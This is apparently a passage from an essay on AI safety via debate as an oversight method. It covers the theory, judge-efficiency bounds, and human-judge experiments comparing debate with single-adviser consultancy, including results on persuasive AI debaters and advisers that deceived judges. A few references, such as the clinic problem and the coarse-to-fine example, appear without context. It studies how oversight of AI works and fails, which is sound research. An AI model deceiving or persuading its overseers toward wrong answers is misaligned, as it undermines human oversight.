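*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a form of oversight in which two AI systems debate before a judge. An opponent that has examined the whole argument chooses where the judge should look. The full case for an answer may branch into more arguments than anyone could read, but the debaters follow only one branch, and each has a reason to steer towards the other's weakest claim.

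Two debaters can locate a mistake in a long chain of steps by repeatedly halving it. One debater states the result at the midpoint, the opponent says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this on that half. Eight rounds are enough to narrow 200 sentences to one. In the clinic problem, the opponent would accept 24 for the morning and dispute 18 for the afternoon, then accept that each nurse sees six patients and dispute that there are three nurses. The judge would only have to check that claim against the question.

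Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake, and the other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They continue until the dispute narrows to a single inference the judge can check without understanding all the terms in it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little a judge would need to read in an ideal case. One debater writes out every step of a computation. The other either accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation built from s logic gates, each with two inputs, the judge needs to read at most

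log₂(s) + 3 bits

The first term is the number of bits needed to locate the disputed gate, and the other three bits are the gate's stated output and its two inputs. For about a million gates, the total is 23 bits.

People would need far more than 23 bits to judge a sentence in ordinary language, because a sentence, unlike a gate with known inputs, may depend on a premise that nobody wrote down. The calculation also assumes that the honest debater can find the error, which obfuscated arguments may prevent, and that the judge checks the step correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops the last assumption. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and someone has to supply both rates for each use.

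### Debates with human judges

Experiments with people have mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. In the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. Debaters and advisers could read the stories and show the judge quotations that software had verified.

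| Judges' accuracy | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | 88% | 78% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.6% | 48.8% |

The results with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) are the best sign that a judge can do well after seeing very little of the source. Most of the debaters came from a university debating team. The debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average, and judges read roughly an eighth as much text as the story contained, including the arguments. They still got about 80% of the possible improvement over guessing, if the researchers are right that the best achievable accuracy was 92.5%. In the invented example, coarse-to-fine review took 30% of the time but kept only 60%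 of the catches.

The researchers also examined why judges made mistakes, and a mistake could have several causes. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round. Debate therefore gives the honest debater much of the job of choosing where to look, and the debater can also choose badly.

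Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 was the debater. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence, often repeated itself and argued poorly for wrong answers, so it was a weak opponent in debates, but judges could also easily tell when it was giving bad advice as an adviser. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results by generating several arguments and selecting the most persuasive. Their judges scored 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers, and 88% after a debate. People who read the whole text score about 89% on questions of this type. In tests with AI judges, the judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as advisers did.

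The comparison with consultancy is less favourable to debate if the adviser is usually right. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. Judges must then have been right about 88% of the time when the adviser was right, to give the overall 74%. With an adviser who is right nine times in ten, accuracy would be

0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% ≈ 85%

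That is about the same as for debate. An opponent helps in the one case in ten where the adviser is wrong. Judges would then reject the wrong answer 60% of the time with a single adviser and perhaps 84% of the time with a debate. Judges who knew that the adviser was usually right might trust it more and reject wrong answers less than 60% of the time.

A hidden story is also a special case, since an overseer can usually access the whole trace and only lacks the time to read it. Results are less consistent when debaters have no private information. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debate under this condition was not significantly better than asking the judge directly, in tests with weak AI judges. An earlier experiment by Parrish and colleagues also found no benefit for human judges, who could read part of the story for a limited time. According to *Training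 Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attributed their better result to longer debates, a larger gap in knowledge and the judge's freedom to ask questions.

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debaters had no hidden text, but judges still became more accurate. When the researchers recalculated the results as group votes weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

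An overseer could also use confidence to decide when to read further, opening more of the trace when confidence is low. Accuracy was 61.3% across all judgements and 74.0% among those made with at least 75% confidence. Only 27.6% of judgements were made with at least 85% confidence, and a quarter of those were still wrong.

None of these experiments tested the narrow version of debate, in which the judge checks a single disputed claim. Judges read the whole exchange, which could be up to 900 words in Khan and colleagues' study. They also always chose between a right answer and a wrong one, so one side always had a real mistake to expose. An overseer reading a trace doesn't know whether it contains a mistake, and an opponent that wins by persuading the judge has a reason to attack a step even in a sound trace. A test of this method would therefore need to include sound traces and count how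 often people reject them.
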